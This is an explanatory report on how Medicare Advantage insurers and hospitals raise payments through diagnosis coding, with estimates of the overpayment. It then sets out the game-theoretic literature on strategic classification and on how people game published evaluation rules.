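Suppose a county's average risk score would be 1.00 if everyone were in traditional Medicare, and private plans add 0.064 to each member's score. If a tenth of the county moves into private plans, the average rises to 1.0064. The slope of the line relating average score to the share of people in private plans gives the coding difference, so the method doesn't require knowing who moved.

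Geruso and Layton based their test on the growth of private plans after 2006. That year Medicare introduced a prescription drug benefit and offered it only through private insurers, who could bundle it with the rest of a member's cover. By 2011 the private share in the average county had risen from 7.1% to 16.2%, though the increase varied widely between counties. The researchers compared each of 3,128 counties with itself over time, after allowing for national changes, state trends and the age of the local population.

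"Upcoding: Evidence from Medicare on Squishy Risk Adjustment" found that private plans gave members risk scores 6.4% higher than the same people would have had in traditional Medicare. For real illness to raise scores that much, 39% of a county's Medicare population would have to become diabetic. The difference reached 8.7% by members' second year in a plan. This might be because insurers code more heavily once they have a member's history, or because people who join at 65 can wait up to two years for a score that includes their diagnoses. The county data cannot separate the two explanations.

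The method would fail if people in the counties where private plans grew fastest were also becoming sicker. Geruso and Layton used the delay in the scoring system to check for this. A person who switches to a private plan keeps a score from traditional Medicare for the first year, so heavier coding should affect the county average only in the second. The effect in the year of the switch was close to zero, which makes a gradual decline in health unlikely. This result does not rule out a burst of illness in that year, because those diagnoses would also enter the score a year later. However, neither deaths nor independently recorded cancer cases among people over 65 rose with private enrolment, which is better evidence against such a burst because insurers cannot influence either measure.

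A separate analysis followed people in Massachusetts as they turned 65 and entered Medicare. It compared 10,337 who joined private plans with 34,901 who chose traditional Medicare and bought supplementary insurance. Before 65, both groups had ordinary commercial cover and their risk scores moved in parallel. Afterwards, the scores of the private-plan group rose faster, by 4.7% to 5.8% on average and by about 10% after three years. These figures are probably too low, because the data left out diagnoses that insurers added by reviewing medical records.

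Part of the increase may come from more contact with doctors, because joining a private plan made people more likely to use care in a given six-month period. But scores still grew faster in private plans when Geruso and Layton counted only periods in which people used care.

Geruso and Layton call the whole difference "upcoding", which covers everything from fraud to extra check-ups that members value. This report calls it coding intensity. They thought much of it was legal. They calculated that, at 2014 prices and enrolment, it would have cost the government $10.2 billion a year without the across-the-board deduction, and about $2.4 billion with the deduction then in force.

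### Insurers and the doctors who write the codes

An insurer profits from a diagnosis but usually needs a doctor to make it. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, because the principal (the insurer) depends on an agent (the doctor) who has different incentives. In KFF's example, the obesity diagnosis is worth $1,968 to the insurer and nothing to a doctor who earns a fee per visit. If the insurer's contract passed on 80% of the government's payment, the doctor's practice would receive about $1,574 of that. If the practice and the insurer had the same owner, the owner would keep the full $1,968.

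Geruso and Layton's results for different types of plan fit this explanation. Scores were about 16% above the traditional Medicare level in plans owned by hospitals or doctors' groups, compared with 6% in all other plans. They were about 10% higher in health maintenance organisations, which tend to work closely with a limited network of doctors, and 7% higher in plans with looser networks. Some plans had no network and paid doctors by procedure at Medicare's standard rates, so they could not reward doctors for coding. Their scores were still about 6% higher, perhaps because they could add diagnoses through home visits and by reviewing medical records themselves.

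Studies of hospitals found a difference between for-profits and not-for-profits, but Geruso and Layton found no significant difference between for-profit and not-for-profit insurers. Scores also did not rise more in places where more doctors used electronic records. The insurer's relationship with its doctors seems to have mattered more than its profit status or the use of electronic records.

Integrated plans might differ in other ways that affect scores, as Geruso and Layton acknowledge. In a 2025 working paper cited by MedPAC, Meyers and colleagues instead followed patients whose own primary care doctors joined corporate practices, mostly in Florida, Texas and California. The scores of patients in private plans rose by 25% within two years and 35% within five. These patients did not use more care, and scores calculated from their prescriptions did not rise, so they had probably not become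 much sicker.

Insurers that are integrated with their doctors don't always code heavily. *Insurer-Level Estimates of Revenue From Differential Coding in Medicare Advantage* (2025), which covered 697 contracts held by 193 insurers, found that risk scores were below the industry average at Kaiser Permanente, whose members mostly see doctors from its own medical groups. According to a news report on the study (AJMC, 2025), UnitedHealth Group received 42% of the $33 billion that heavier coding brought the industry in 2021.

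### Chart reviews and health assessments

Insurers have two main ways to add diagnoses that a member's doctor did not put on a bill. One is a *chart review*, in which the insurer or a contractor searches medical records for conditions missing from the bills and reports them to the government, sometimes without telling the doctor or the patient. The rules allow an added diagnosis if it was made at a real appointment or hospital stay and the record supports it. Traditional Medicare has no equivalent to chart reviews.

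A *health risk assessment* is a questionnaire about a person's health. Everyone in Medicare can have one at an annual wellness visit, but private insurers also send nurses and other clinicians to members' homes to do them. Insurers value these home visits partly because diagnoses expire each year. If a member with diabetes has not seen a doctor this year, a home visit can put the condition back on record.

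MedPAC counted the conditions that each channel added to the 2022 records, which determined payments in 2023.

| | Chart reviews | Health risk assessments |
|---|---|---|
| Members with at least one paid condition identified | 12.0 million | 7.7 million |
| Conditions identified | 33.2 million | 17.1 million |
| Conditions found in no other record that year | 9.0 million | 5.7 million |
| Payments for those conditions | $24 billion | $15 billion |

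Together the two channels brought insurers about $34 billion, which is less than the sum of the two figures, presumably because some conditions are counted in both. The two channels account for about half of the gap in scores between private plans and traditional Medicare in 2023. Most of the other half probably comes from the treating doctors. Some insurers, for example, send doctors a list of a patient's suspected conditions and pay them for each completed form or each diagnosis submitted.

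Home visits bring in about $3 billion, a fifth of the $15 billion from assessments, and wellness visits bring in the rest. Medicare's administrators have worried for years that home visits mainly collect diagnoses and seldom lead to treatment, but chart reviews bring in eight times as much. According to KFF, a third of the diagnoses that chart reviews added in 2022 had no link to a particular appointment or hospital stay. Fiedler (2026) cites an estimate that chart reviews without such a link alone raised average scores by 1.8% in 2021.

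A condition that appears only in a chart review or an assessment may still be real, and a doctor may have treated it. Insurers do not report every appointment to the government, so a chart review may find a condition that was treated at an unreported one. Assessments are less reliable, because some depend on what patients say about themselves and may record a past illness as current.

Laboratory tests and medical records help show whether private-plan members are really sicker. A study by Oseran and colleagues, which MedPAC cites, used both and found that obesity and chronic kidney disease were no more common in private plans than in traditional Medicare. However, another study found that private plans reported obesity 96% more often and moderate kidney disease 56% more often. Sicker members cannot explain gaps like these, but fuller reporting could if doctors in traditional Medicare leave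 many real cases off their bills.

Diabetes is harder to explain that way. In Oseran's data, it was more common in private plans than in traditional Medicare, but the private plans reported diabetes without complications less often and diabetes with complications far more often. Medicare used to pay plans more for diabetes with complications.

### How large the difference is now

MedPAC estimates that private-plan members' risk scores were about 14% higher in 2024 than those of comparable people in traditional Medicare, down from 17% in 2023. It projects a 10% gap for 2026. Most of the decline comes from a revised risk formula that removes or limits the conditions private plans recorded unusually often. After the 5.9% deduction, scores would still be about 4% higher in 2026, a difference worth $22 billion.

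Risk scores varied widely between insurers. Among the ten largest in 2024, they ranged from about 8% below the traditional Medicare level to about 20% above it. The deduction is the same for every plan, so plans covering 16% of members between them lost more from it than they had gained from any extra coding.

Heavy coding also helps an insurer compete. MedPAC gives a hypothetical example of plans with identical members who cost $900 a month each. A plan with an average risk score of 0.97 has $15 per member to spend on extras such as dental care, while one that codes its members up to 1.03 has $52. A plan with a score of 0.97 and the highest quality rating has $49, slightly less than the plan that codes heavily. Scott Sarran, a member of MedPAC, told HMP Global Learning Network that the system creates "irresistible incentives to play the game".

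MedPAC's estimate depends on which people it treats as comparable. MedPAC (2023) divides the average private-plan score by the average traditional Medicare score, then divides the result by the same ratio for scores based only on demographics. In a hypothetical case where private-plan members scored 10% higher than people in traditional Medicare but their demographics predicted a score 2% lower, the coding difference would be 1.10 ÷ 0.98, or about 12%.

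The method assumes that people of the same age, sex, Medicaid eligibility and nursing-home status are equally ill on average in private plans and traditional Medicare. MedPAC (2026), a conference poster, lists this among its limitations, since the method attributes every remaining difference to coding. The estimate is too high if private plans attract sicker people than their demographics suggest, and too low if they attract healthier people.

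The evidence suggests that MedPAC's estimate is too low. In Massachusetts, people who later chose private plans had risk scores about 11% lower before age 65 than those who later chose traditional Medicare with supplementary insurance. These data come from one state and are more than a decade old, and people who buy supplementary insurance may be unusually ill. But three recent studies that MedPAC cites, using other methods or data, produced slightly higher estimates than its own.

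Medicare's own analysts estimate that a much smaller excess remains after the deduction, between 1.5 and 2.0 percentage points (Albanese and colleagues, 2026). Adler, Feyman and Ippolito (2026) explain in *Contextualizing new estimates of coding intensity in Medicare advantage* that the analysts applied the revised formula to data from 2022, before the formula came into use, and assumed that insurers would not change their coding in response.

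In *MedPAC*, a memo for the industry group Better Medicare Alliance, Buck (2026) presents this result as a correction of MedPAC's earlier estimate of 10%. But both figures can be right, because the 10% is for what the government actually overpaid in 2022 under the old formula, while the analysts calculated what it would have overpaid under the new one.

The two sets of estimates agree well when they use the same formula. MedPAC calculates that if the new formula had applied in full in 2024, scores would have been about 9% too high before the deduction and roughly 2.6% too high after it. Coding intensity has recently grown by about 0.7 points a year, so two more years of growth would bring the figure to about 4%, which matches MedPAC's projection for 2026. Most of the gap between 2% and 4% therefore comes from growth in coding intensity since 2022.

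AHIP, the insurers' trade association, raises a different objection in *CMS Effectively Rebuts MedPAC Estimates on Coding Intensity in Medicare* (2025). It points out that Medicare's administrators could have raised the deduction for 2026 but kept it at the legal minimum of 5.9%, which they said their own analysis had found sufficient. This is weak evidence against MedPAC, because even the analysts' low estimate leaves an excess after a 5.9% deduction.

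Buck also cites an industry report's claim that a change of method nearly quadrupled MedPAC's estimate of total overpayments in 2024. That total covers more than coding. About three-quarters of the $76 billion estimated for 2026 arises because people who join private plans cost less than their risk scores predict, even before the plans influence their coding or care. Revising an older method also raised MedPAC's estimate for coding in 2021, but by less, from 10.8% to 13.2%.

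MedPAC's figure for 2026 is a projection and could be well off. In 2025, MedPAC projected a difference of 16% for that year, but it now estimates 12% because the new formula cut scores by more than it had expected and coding grew more slowly. Neither the 2026 projection nor the analysts' estimate explicitly allows for insurers adapting to the new formula. In *The Game(ing) isn't Over*, Correa and Patil expect insurers to adapt and note that companies already sell training and software to help them do so. Insurers have recovered from a cut before. The deduction reached its present level in 2018, when coding still raised payments by about 4%, and by 2022 coding raised them by 10%.

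## A mathematical model of gaming a known rule

A payer that wants its formula to keep working after insurers adapt to it has to predict how they will adapt before it publishes the formula. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this problem as a two-player game, and much of the later theory builds on that model.

"Strategic Classification" opens with the example of a school that might admit pupils based on the number of books in their parents' home, because that number is highly correlated with success at school. But books are cheap, and parents who knew the rule could fill an attic with books nobody would read, which would make the number a worse predictor of success.

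### The evaluator moves first

The evaluator begins by publishing a rule, f, which assigns 1 to every report it accepts and 0 to every report it rejects. A submitter whose true features are x reads the rule and chooses a report, x′, that makes the following as large as possible:

f(x′) − c(x, x′)

Here c(x, x′) is the manipulation cost of reporting x′ when the truth is x, measured in units where acceptance is worth 1. An honest report has zero cost, so anyone the rule would accept on an honest report tells the truth. Anyone it would reject finds the accepted report with the lowest cost and submits it if that cost is less than 1.

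The evaluator aims to give submitters the decisions they deserve on their true features, x, but it sees only x′. Hardt and colleagues assume that it knows the costs, so it can work out how submitters would respond to any rule and choose the rule that will be most accurate after they respond.

Economists call this a Stackelberg competition, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower responds. The evaluator gains from going first because it can set a rule that works once people game it, even though the rule would look wrong for honest reports.

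### A worked example

Suppose submitters' quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and those at 0.6 or above deserve acceptance. An honest report equals the submitter's quality. Raising a report reduces the submitter's payoff by 5 per unit, and acceptance adds 1, so nobody will raise a report by more than 0.2.

An evaluator that ignored gaming would set the cutoff at 0.6. Everyone between 0.4 and 0.6 would then report 0.6 and get in. The evaluator would accept 60% of submitters, and a third of those would be undeserving.

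If it sets the cutoff at 0.8 instead, a submitter at 0.59 would face a cost of 1.05 to get in and gives up, while one at 0.61 faces a cost of 0.95 and gets in. The rule again accepts exactly the people who deserve it, even though half of them reported falsely. The false reports are all 0.8, so no reports fall between 0.6 and 0.8. German hospitals' birth records show a similar pattern, with many babies just under 1,500 grams and very few just over.

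Submitters spend the same total on gaming under both cutoffs, but raising the cutoff from 0.6 to 0.8 shifts that spending from undeserving submitters trying to get in to deserving ones trying to avoid being mistaken for undeserving.

### What the theorem requires of costs

The example has one feature, and real submissions may have hundreds. Hardt and colleagues proved that an evaluator can still reduce its problem to choosing a single cutoff if the manipulation cost is *separable*, meaning that it has the form

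c(x, x′) = max{0, c₂(x′) − c₁(x)}

One function is the cost of what the submitter reports, and the other is the amount deducted for what is already true. Books fit this form because a family that has 50 books and wants to show 100 pays only for the 50 it lacks. In the worked example, both functions are 5 times quality.

A submitter who games will choose the accepted report with the lowest c₂, so only that lowest value determines who is accepted. The evaluator can also accept every report with a higher c₂ without accepting any additional submitters. Any rule, however complicated, therefore has the same effect as a cutoff on c₂.

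To find the cutoff, the evaluator collects examples of people, knowing each person's true features and whether they deserve to be accepted. For each person, it calculates the cutoff that would only just accept them, then counts the mistakes that cutoff would make on the whole sample. It publishes the cutoff with the fewest mistakes. With enough examples, this cutoff's accuracy comes as close as the evaluator likes to the best that any rule could achieve when people game it, though the theorem does not guarantee that the best accuracy is high.

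With several features, the cheapest one can determine how far the cutoff must move. In Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, the evaluator adds up features with weights wᵢ, raising feature i costs αᵢ per unit, and acceptance is worth β. The evaluator must then raise its cutoff by

β × the largest value of wᵢ/αᵢ

Suppose two features each have a weight of 1, and raising them by one unit takes 5 and 50 units of effort, respectively. Submitters put all their effort into the easier feature, so the cutoff has to rise by 0.2, the same as if the harder feature were not there.

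Separable costs imply that, for any two reports, moving in at least one direction is free, which *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) calls unrealistic. The implication is plausible for a hospital deciding whether to list a complication, since leaving it out takes no effort. It is much less plausible for job applicants, since a nurse trying to look like a lawyer and a lawyer trying to look like a nurse would both have to work at it.

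Hardt and colleagues proved that, for general cost functions, even finding a rule close to the best one is NP-hard, so no efficient method can do it in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. This holds even if the evaluator knows what every submitter deserves. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) therefore also considers locally optimal rules.

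In practice, an evaluator will have only a rough idea of the costs. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on real spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, and simulated the spammers' responses. Their cost function roughly reflected the revenue a spammer would lose by changing a message. The method beat a standard classifier even when the cost function was substantially wrong and there was only a little gaming. Hybrids of the two often gave an excellent trade-off between accuracy and resistance to gaming.

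### Social burden

Hardt and colleagues judge a rule by its accuracy, and a cutoff of 0.8 in the worked example is perfectly accurate. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) also consider a rule's social burden, which is the least effort a deserving submitter needs to get accepted, averaged over all deserving submitters.

At a cutoff of 0.8, deserving submitters between 0.6 and 0.8 bear a burden that falls from 1 at the bottom of that range to 0 at the top, averaging 0.5. The other half of the deserving bear none, so the social burden is 0.25. On average, the deserving lose a quarter of the value of being accepted.

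| Cutoff | Lowest quality accepted | Share of all submitters misjudged | Social burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 20% | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 10% | 0.06 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | none | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 10% | 0.56 |

Milli and colleagues proved that this trade-off is general. If looking more deserving takes effort or money and looking less deserving takes neither, any rule that is more accurate than the cutoff for honest reports also imposes a larger social burden. They argue that evaluators should often choose a cutoff between the two extremes. In the example, moving from 0.6 to 0.7 removes half the mistakes and adds only a quarter of the burden that moving to 0.8 would. An aid agency allocating money after a disaster might choose such a compromise, because the people in greatest need may find it very hard to prove, while false claims use up money meant for them.

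An evaluator that adjusted its cutoff only to the reports it currently receives might also settle below 0.8. At a cutoff of 0.7, everyone between 0.5 and 0.7 reports exactly 0.7, and half of them are deserving. If reports stayed the same, moving the cutoff just above 0.7 would exclude as many deserving people as undeserving ones, so the evaluator would gain nothing. Game theorists call such stopping points Nash equilibria, and Milli and colleagues count it as an advantage that they impose less burden than the leader's best cutoff.

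Social burden counts what submitters would need to spend to get in, even if they don't spend it. At a cutoff of 0.9, a submitter at 0.65 would need to spend 1.25 and so spends nothing, but the 1.25 still enters the average. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) counts only what deserving people actually spend. The difference matters when gaming is more expensive for some people than for others.

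### Unequal costs

Suppose a second group has the same spread of quality, but raising a report costs its members 10 per unit. They might lack the money for coaching or have nobody to tell them what the evaluator looks for. None of them will raise a report by more than 0.1, so a cutoff of 0.8 shuts out everyone in the group whose quality is below 0.7. That includes a quarter of its deserving members, those between 0.6 and 0.7.

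The second group's social burden is 0.5, twice that of the first. Its deserving members actually spend less on average, 0.125 compared with 0.25, but only because many of them have given up. Social burden captures that loss, whereas average spending makes the second group look better off.

Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, studied what an evaluator should do when it must apply one rule to both groups. A cutoff of 0.8 sorts the first group perfectly, and a cutoff of 0.7 sorts the second perfectly. A cutoff outside that range causes avoidable mistakes. With a cutoff between the two, the evaluator's only mistakes are accepting undeserving people from the first group, who can game the rule more easily, and rejecting deserving people from the second. At 0.75, for example, it accepts people in the first group with true scores as low as 0.55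 but rejects people in the second with true scores below 0.65.

If the groups are the same size and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, all cutoffs from 0.7 to 0.8 are equally accurate, misjudging 5% of submitters. But if the low-cost group is larger, or if a wrongful acceptance does more harm than a wrongful rejection, the evaluator does best at 0.8, where all the mistakes are in the high-cost group. An employer that worries more about hiring bad candidates than about missing good ones would choose 0.8.

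Hu and colleagues also examined subsidies for the high-cost group. They found cases in which a subsidy helps only the evaluator, leaving some submitters in both groups worse off and none better off. This happens in the worked example if the cutoff is 0.7 and the evaluator starts to pay half of the second group's costs. Both groups now pay 5 per unit themselves, so the evaluator can raise the cutoff to 0.8 and sort everyone correctly. In the second group, a member at 0.65 now pays 0.75 to get in instead of 0.50, and one at 0.75 pays 0.25 instead of nothing. In the first group, undeserving people between 0.5 and 0.6 lose their places, and deserving people below 0.8 pay more than before. The evaluator gains overall if avoiding a mistake is worth more to it than acceptance is to a submitter.

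Groups can also differ in their honest reports. Milli and colleagues give the example of an employer that counts grammatical errors in job applications. Careless applicants make more errors, but so do careful non-native speakers, who would find a higher bar harder to meet. In a sample of 301,536 American credit scores, the researchers found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. In their model, raising the cutoff for a loan would widen the gap in burden between the two groups. They observed the difference in scores but assumed how hard it is to raise a score, so the data do not show how large the gap in burden is.

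### When gaming becomes cheap

With a single group, suppose that reports cannot go above 1, as with a percentage or a top grade. If gaming costs k per unit, a submitter will raise a report by at most 1/k. The evaluator therefore needs a cutoff of 0.6 + 1/k, which is above the highest possible report when k is less than 2.5.

| Cost per unit | Best cutoff | Undeserving people accepted, as a share of all submitters | Social burden |
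|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 | none | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.8 | none | 0.25 |
| 2.5 | 1.0 | none | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 10% | 0.40 |
| 1.25 | 1.0 | 40% | 0.25 |

As long as the evaluator can still raise its cutoff, easier gaming makes deserving people worse off. Halving the cost of gaming from 10 to 5 doubles what they have to spend, because everyone can now exaggerate twice as much and the cutoff has to rise to match. The evaluator's accuracy stays perfect, so monitoring its mistakes alone would not reveal the harm.

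At a gaming cost of 2.5, every deserving submitter has to send in a perfect report. Below that, no cutoff separates the deserving from the undeserving, because some undeserving people also find a perfect report worth sending. At a cost of 2, everyone above 0.5 reports 1. At 1.25, so many undeserving people get in that the evaluator would make just as many mistakes by rejecting everybody. Below 1.25, rejecting everybody is better than any cutoff the evaluator could set.

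Medicare's severity tiers have this kind of ceiling, so the payer cannot reserve a higher tier for hospitals whose patients are sicker than the top tier requires.

### How well the assumptions fit medical billing

Of the model's assumptions, medical billing best fits the one that the rule is known. Hospitals and insurers don't have to discover which diagnoses pay, unlike submitters facing a hidden rule. But not everyone makes full use of a published rule. German hospitals hardly altered recorded birth weights around the obscure 875-gram threshold, though it was as public as the one at 1,500 grams.

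Payers know much less about the cost of gaming than the model requires. Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024), in *Who's Gaming the System?*, note that penalties for upcoding in Medicare are too rare for anyone to say what upcoding costs an insurer, and that the cost may vary between insurers. They represent each insurer's reluctance to game with a number, λ. They assume the insurer reports the diagnosis rate that maximises its payment minus λ times a cost, which grows with the gap between the reported and true rates.

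In their example, 5% of one plan's members have a condition and the plan's λ is 10, so it does best by reporting 10%. In a second plan, 12% of members have the condition and λ is 30, so it does best by reporting only about 14%. An auditor who compared reported rates would pursue the second plan, although the first reports twice its true rate.

Chang and colleagues proved that nobody can calculate λ from reported rates without knowing the true rates. But an auditor can rank plans by estimating what each would have reported for the same patients. When Chang and colleagues did this with Medicare claims, the ranking correlated with how common for-profit providers were, which fits the earlier evidence on for-profit hospitals. However, their method counts every difference in reporting between plans with similar patients as gaming, so a plan that recorded real illness more fully would appear to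 game more.

Medicare applies a uniform deduction to private plans' risk scores, although extra coding costs some plans more than others. Like a raised cutoff, the deduction allows for an average amount of extra coding, so it overpays plans that code heavily and underpays plans that code lightly. Hu and colleagues' model predicts errors in these directions, although their rule only accepts or rejects, while the deduction changes the size of a payment.

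#### Submitters who do not game

The model assumes that submitters game the rule whenever the gain exceeds the cost. German hospitals gamed birth weights less consistently than that. They still recorded some babies at just over 1,500 grams, and the share they moved across a threshold rose only gradually as the payment increased, whereas the model predicts that all submitters with the same costs would switch at once. The hospitals may have missed some opportunities, or their staff may have had scruples, which the model would treat as a high manipulation cost. The birth records cannot distinguish between these explanations.

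A payer that expects everyone to game can do a lot of harm. Suppose that only 30% of submitters in the worked example are willing to game, and that willingness has nothing to do with quality. With a cutoff of 0.6, the payer misjudges 6% of submitters, all of them undeserving people who get in by gaming. With a cutoff of 0.8, it misjudges 14%, all of them deserving people who are rejected because they told the truth. The higher cutoff is more accurate only when more than half of submitters are willing to game.

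*Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) allows for error in a different way, by having each submitter respond to a slightly distorted version of the rule. The best cutoff is then less strict than the one for perfect responses. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of research on predictions that change what they predict, notes that this approach leads to more robust conclusions. Assuming perfect responses makes the mathematics easier but tends to make evaluators' rules too harsh.

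#### Changes in true quality

Hardt and colleagues treat every change in a submitter's features as cosmetic. Private Medicare insurers can also change the truth, for example by treating members early enough to prevent illness. Zapzalka, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification*, separate false reports from real changes by looking at what should follow from a diagnosis. Real diabetes leads to further costs, and a false record of diabetes does not. Their formula is, in simplified form,

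share of false diagnoses = (true effect − apparent effect) ÷ true effect

Suppose, using invented figures, that diabetes adds $3,000 a year to a person's costs, but a plan's recorded diabetics cost only $2,400 more than similar members. Then 20% of the plan's diabetes diagnoses are false. The researchers estimate the true effect from traditional Medicare, where nobody gains from a false diagnosis. Their method outperformed the alternatives they tried on Medicare data.

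This method can undercount false diagnoses, because unrecorded cases in traditional Medicare make the effect of the disease look smaller. In the earlier example of ten people, the effect looked like $2,667 instead of $3,000. An analyst who used the lower figure here would conclude that 10% of the plan's diagnoses were false, half the correct share. The method can also overcount false diagnoses if a plan records many mild but real cases, because some of those would appear to be invented.

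When changes in features do reflect changes in quality, a strict cutoff is harder to justify. Suppose that everyone in the worked example who raises a report also raises their quality by the same amount. Then any cutoff from 0.6 to 0.8 produces no mistakes. But with a cutoff of 0.6, people who already deserved acceptance don't have to change anything, and those between 0.4 and 0.6 improve enough to deserve it, which increases the deserving share from 40% to 60%. Shrivastava and colleagues proved that when quality responds in this way but chance also plays a part, the best cutoff is between the one for honest reports and the one for pure gaming.

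Their result depends on the strong assumption that a person who acquires new features becomes as likely to deserve acceptance as the people who had those features all along. This is reasonable for someone who takes a training course, but not for a family that fills its attic with unread books, because the books would not improve the child's schoolwork.

### Several rounds and several tests

The original game ends after one move by each side, but submitters take time to learn a rule. Milli and colleagues mention self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to trade tips on gaming Amazon's book recommendations. They suggest that when submitters learn gradually, the evaluator should also raise its cutoff gradually, so that honest submitters don't face a higher cutoff before the gaming has begun.

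Many evaluators also use several tests in sequence. An employer might screen applications, then set a written task, then interview. Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Strategic Screening*, showed that this can make gaming easier, because an applicant who has passed one test can ignore it while preparing for the next.

In their example, an applicant has two features, a and b, both starting at 0. The first test requires 4b − 3a to be at least 1, and the second requires a to be at least 1. The effort of a change is the straight-line distance between the old features and the new ones. To pass both tests at once, the applicant has to raise both features to 1, which takes √2, or about 1.41. If the tests come one after the other, the applicant can raise b to 0.25 for the first and then raise a to 1 for the second, for a total of 1.25. At that point 4b − 3a is −2, so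 the applicant would fail the first test, but doesn't have to take it again.

The saving in effort can be much larger. Cohen and colleagues construct pairs of tests that take 3 units of effort to pass one after the other, but an arbitrarily large amount to pass together. An applicant who starts by failing every test gains from taking them separately only if raising some feature helps on one test and hurts on another. Here, raising a helps on the second test and hurts on the first. Some real criteria also conflict in this way. American borrowers, for instance, can improve their credit scores by carrying a balance on a card, but only if it is not too close to the limit.

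An employer that wants to avoid every bad hire can raise the bar on each test by the most an applicant could manage to fake. Cohen and colleagues proved that this accepts as many deserving applicants as possible without accepting any undeserving ones. With these higher bars, the employer does better giving the tests one at a time than together, because deserving applicants can then clear each bar separately. The employer still rejects deserving applicants who cannot or will not exaggerate.

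*Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) models submitters who choose between gaming and improvement as they move through a series of increasingly difficult tests. Each level brings a larger reward than the one below, and a submitter who does badly can drop back down. In a single round, submitters always game, because gaming takes less effort than improvement to get the same score. Over many rounds, improvement has an advantage because most of it carries over to the next test, while gaming has to be redone each time.

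In one simulation by Huang and colleagues, gaming cost 0.75 per unit and improvement 0.80, and submitters kept 90% of their true quality from one round to the next. Holding a score of 1 by gaming alone eventually costs 0.75 every round, while someone whose true quality has reached 1 needs to replace only the tenth that is lost, at a cost of 0.08. As the researchers divided the same climb into more, smaller steps, submitters who never gamed reached higher levels and earned more than those who never improved.

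A little honest effort by submitters can leave the evaluator worse off. Submitters who mostly gamed but occasionally improved reached more levels at which they could cheat, and the tests became less accurate. The proofs cover only submitters who look one round ahead, although in a further simulation far-sighted submitters could also favour improvement.

Small steps stop working when gaming takes far less effort than improvement or when the rewards are very large. The simulation is a mild test of this because it set the effort for the two at almost the same level, 0.75 and 0.80. Medicare's yearly expiry of diagnoses also forces insurers to repeat any gaming, as the ladder does, but repeating it may cost less once an insurer has a member's history on file.

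## How submitters learn what a rule rewards

The basic model of strategic classification assumes that submitters know the rule. Even Huang and colleagues (2026) make every parameter of their series of tests public. Real submitters have to find out what an evaluator rewards, and how they do this affects how soon gaming starts and who can take part.

### Sources of knowledge

The simplest way to learn what a rule rewards is to read it, if it is published. A hospital that reads Medicare's list of complications knows which words in a chart increase its payment. It still has to work out which patients qualify and get a doctor to write those words in their charts.

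If the evaluator keeps its rule private, submitters can learn from its decisions. Each decision reveals little, because a refused applicant knows that her application fell short but not which part was inadequate. Decisions also reflect the rule in force at the time, which may have changed since. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) note in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* that universities in centralised admission systems often publish past cutoff scores, and applicants may assume that this year's will be similar.

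Submitters learn more by pooling what they know. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) describes volunteers who collected data from the public to reconstruct the secret formula behind Germany's SCHUFA credit scores. Groups can also experiment. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) cites ride-hailing drivers who logged off together, waited for the pricing algorithm to raise fares in response to the apparent shortage, then went back to work.

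Organisations with enough at stake hire specialists. Membership of the American Academy of Professional Coders more than doubled in about ten years, according to Gowrisankaran and colleagues, and demand for clinical coders in Australia rose 62%. Hospitals also bought electronic record systems, partly to improve their billing. After Medicare tightened its definition of a complication in 2007, the share of stays in the best-paid codes rose by 1.64 percentage points more at hospitals that already had electronic records than at those without. The difference was 2.21 points for medical patients but −2.03 points for surgical patients, probably because surgeons use the systems less.

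Better software could have helped hospitals to inflate bills or to record real conditions more fully. To distinguish the two, Gowrisankaran and colleagues looked at complications that hospitals should be able to prevent, such as infections from urinary catheters. In late 2008 Medicare began to pay less when patients acquired these complications in hospital. Hospitals with electronic records then reported relatively more of them, which reduced the hospitals' payments. This suggests that the software led to fuller reporting, although a hospital could record its penalised complications honestly and still inflate other diagnoses.

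Finally, a submitter may be able to practise on a copy of the evaluator. The software that assigns hospital stays to DRGs, called a grouper, is available outside Medicare. A coder can enter a patient's diagnoses, see the resulting payment group, change one diagnosis and run the grouper again before sending the bill.

### The slow spread of heart-failure codes

Hospitals can be slow to use even a public rule. Under Medicare's 2007 reform, a secondary diagnosis of heart failure stopped counting as a complication if it didn't specify the type. A chronic type counted as a minor complication and an acute type as a major one. A hospital could often earn more for the same patient by getting a more precise note from the doctor.

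*Adoption and Learning Across Hospitals* (Sacarny, 2018) measured how much of this money hospitals collected. Sacarny ran each heart-failure patient's claim through a grouper as the hospital had submitted it, then again with the vague code, a chronic code and an acute code in turn. Hospitals could have raised their Medicare revenue by more than 2% by always naming the type of heart failure. In the years after the reform, they captured only about half of that increase.

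A likely explanation for such a large shortfall is that hospitals depended on doctors, who bill Medicare separately and earned nothing extra for naming the type of heart failure. Ignorance of the rule is unlikely to explain it, because the codes were public. Sacarny tested whether doctors' own habits explained the differences between hospitals by comparing how the same doctors documented heart failure at different hospitals. About four-fifths of the variation came from the hospitals, which differed in how well they got the details from their doctors.

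Hospitals that used the specific codes more often tended to have better survival rates after heart attacks, closer ties with doctors, and electronic records. These are only correlations, but they suggest that good management mattered more than willingness to game the rules. A payer who sees little change in the first year of a new rule therefore cannot assume that submitters have finished adapting. A better-run hospital, or a company selling AI coding software, could still find the money they have missed.

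### When submitters guess wrong

An evaluator might hide its rule to prevent gaming. Ghalme and colleagues compare the error rates of an evaluator that publishes its rule and one that keeps the same rule secret, and call the difference the *price of opacity*.

In the earlier worked example, submitters at 0.6 or above deserve acceptance and nobody will raise a report by more than 0.2, so a public cutoff of 0.8 produces no mistakes.

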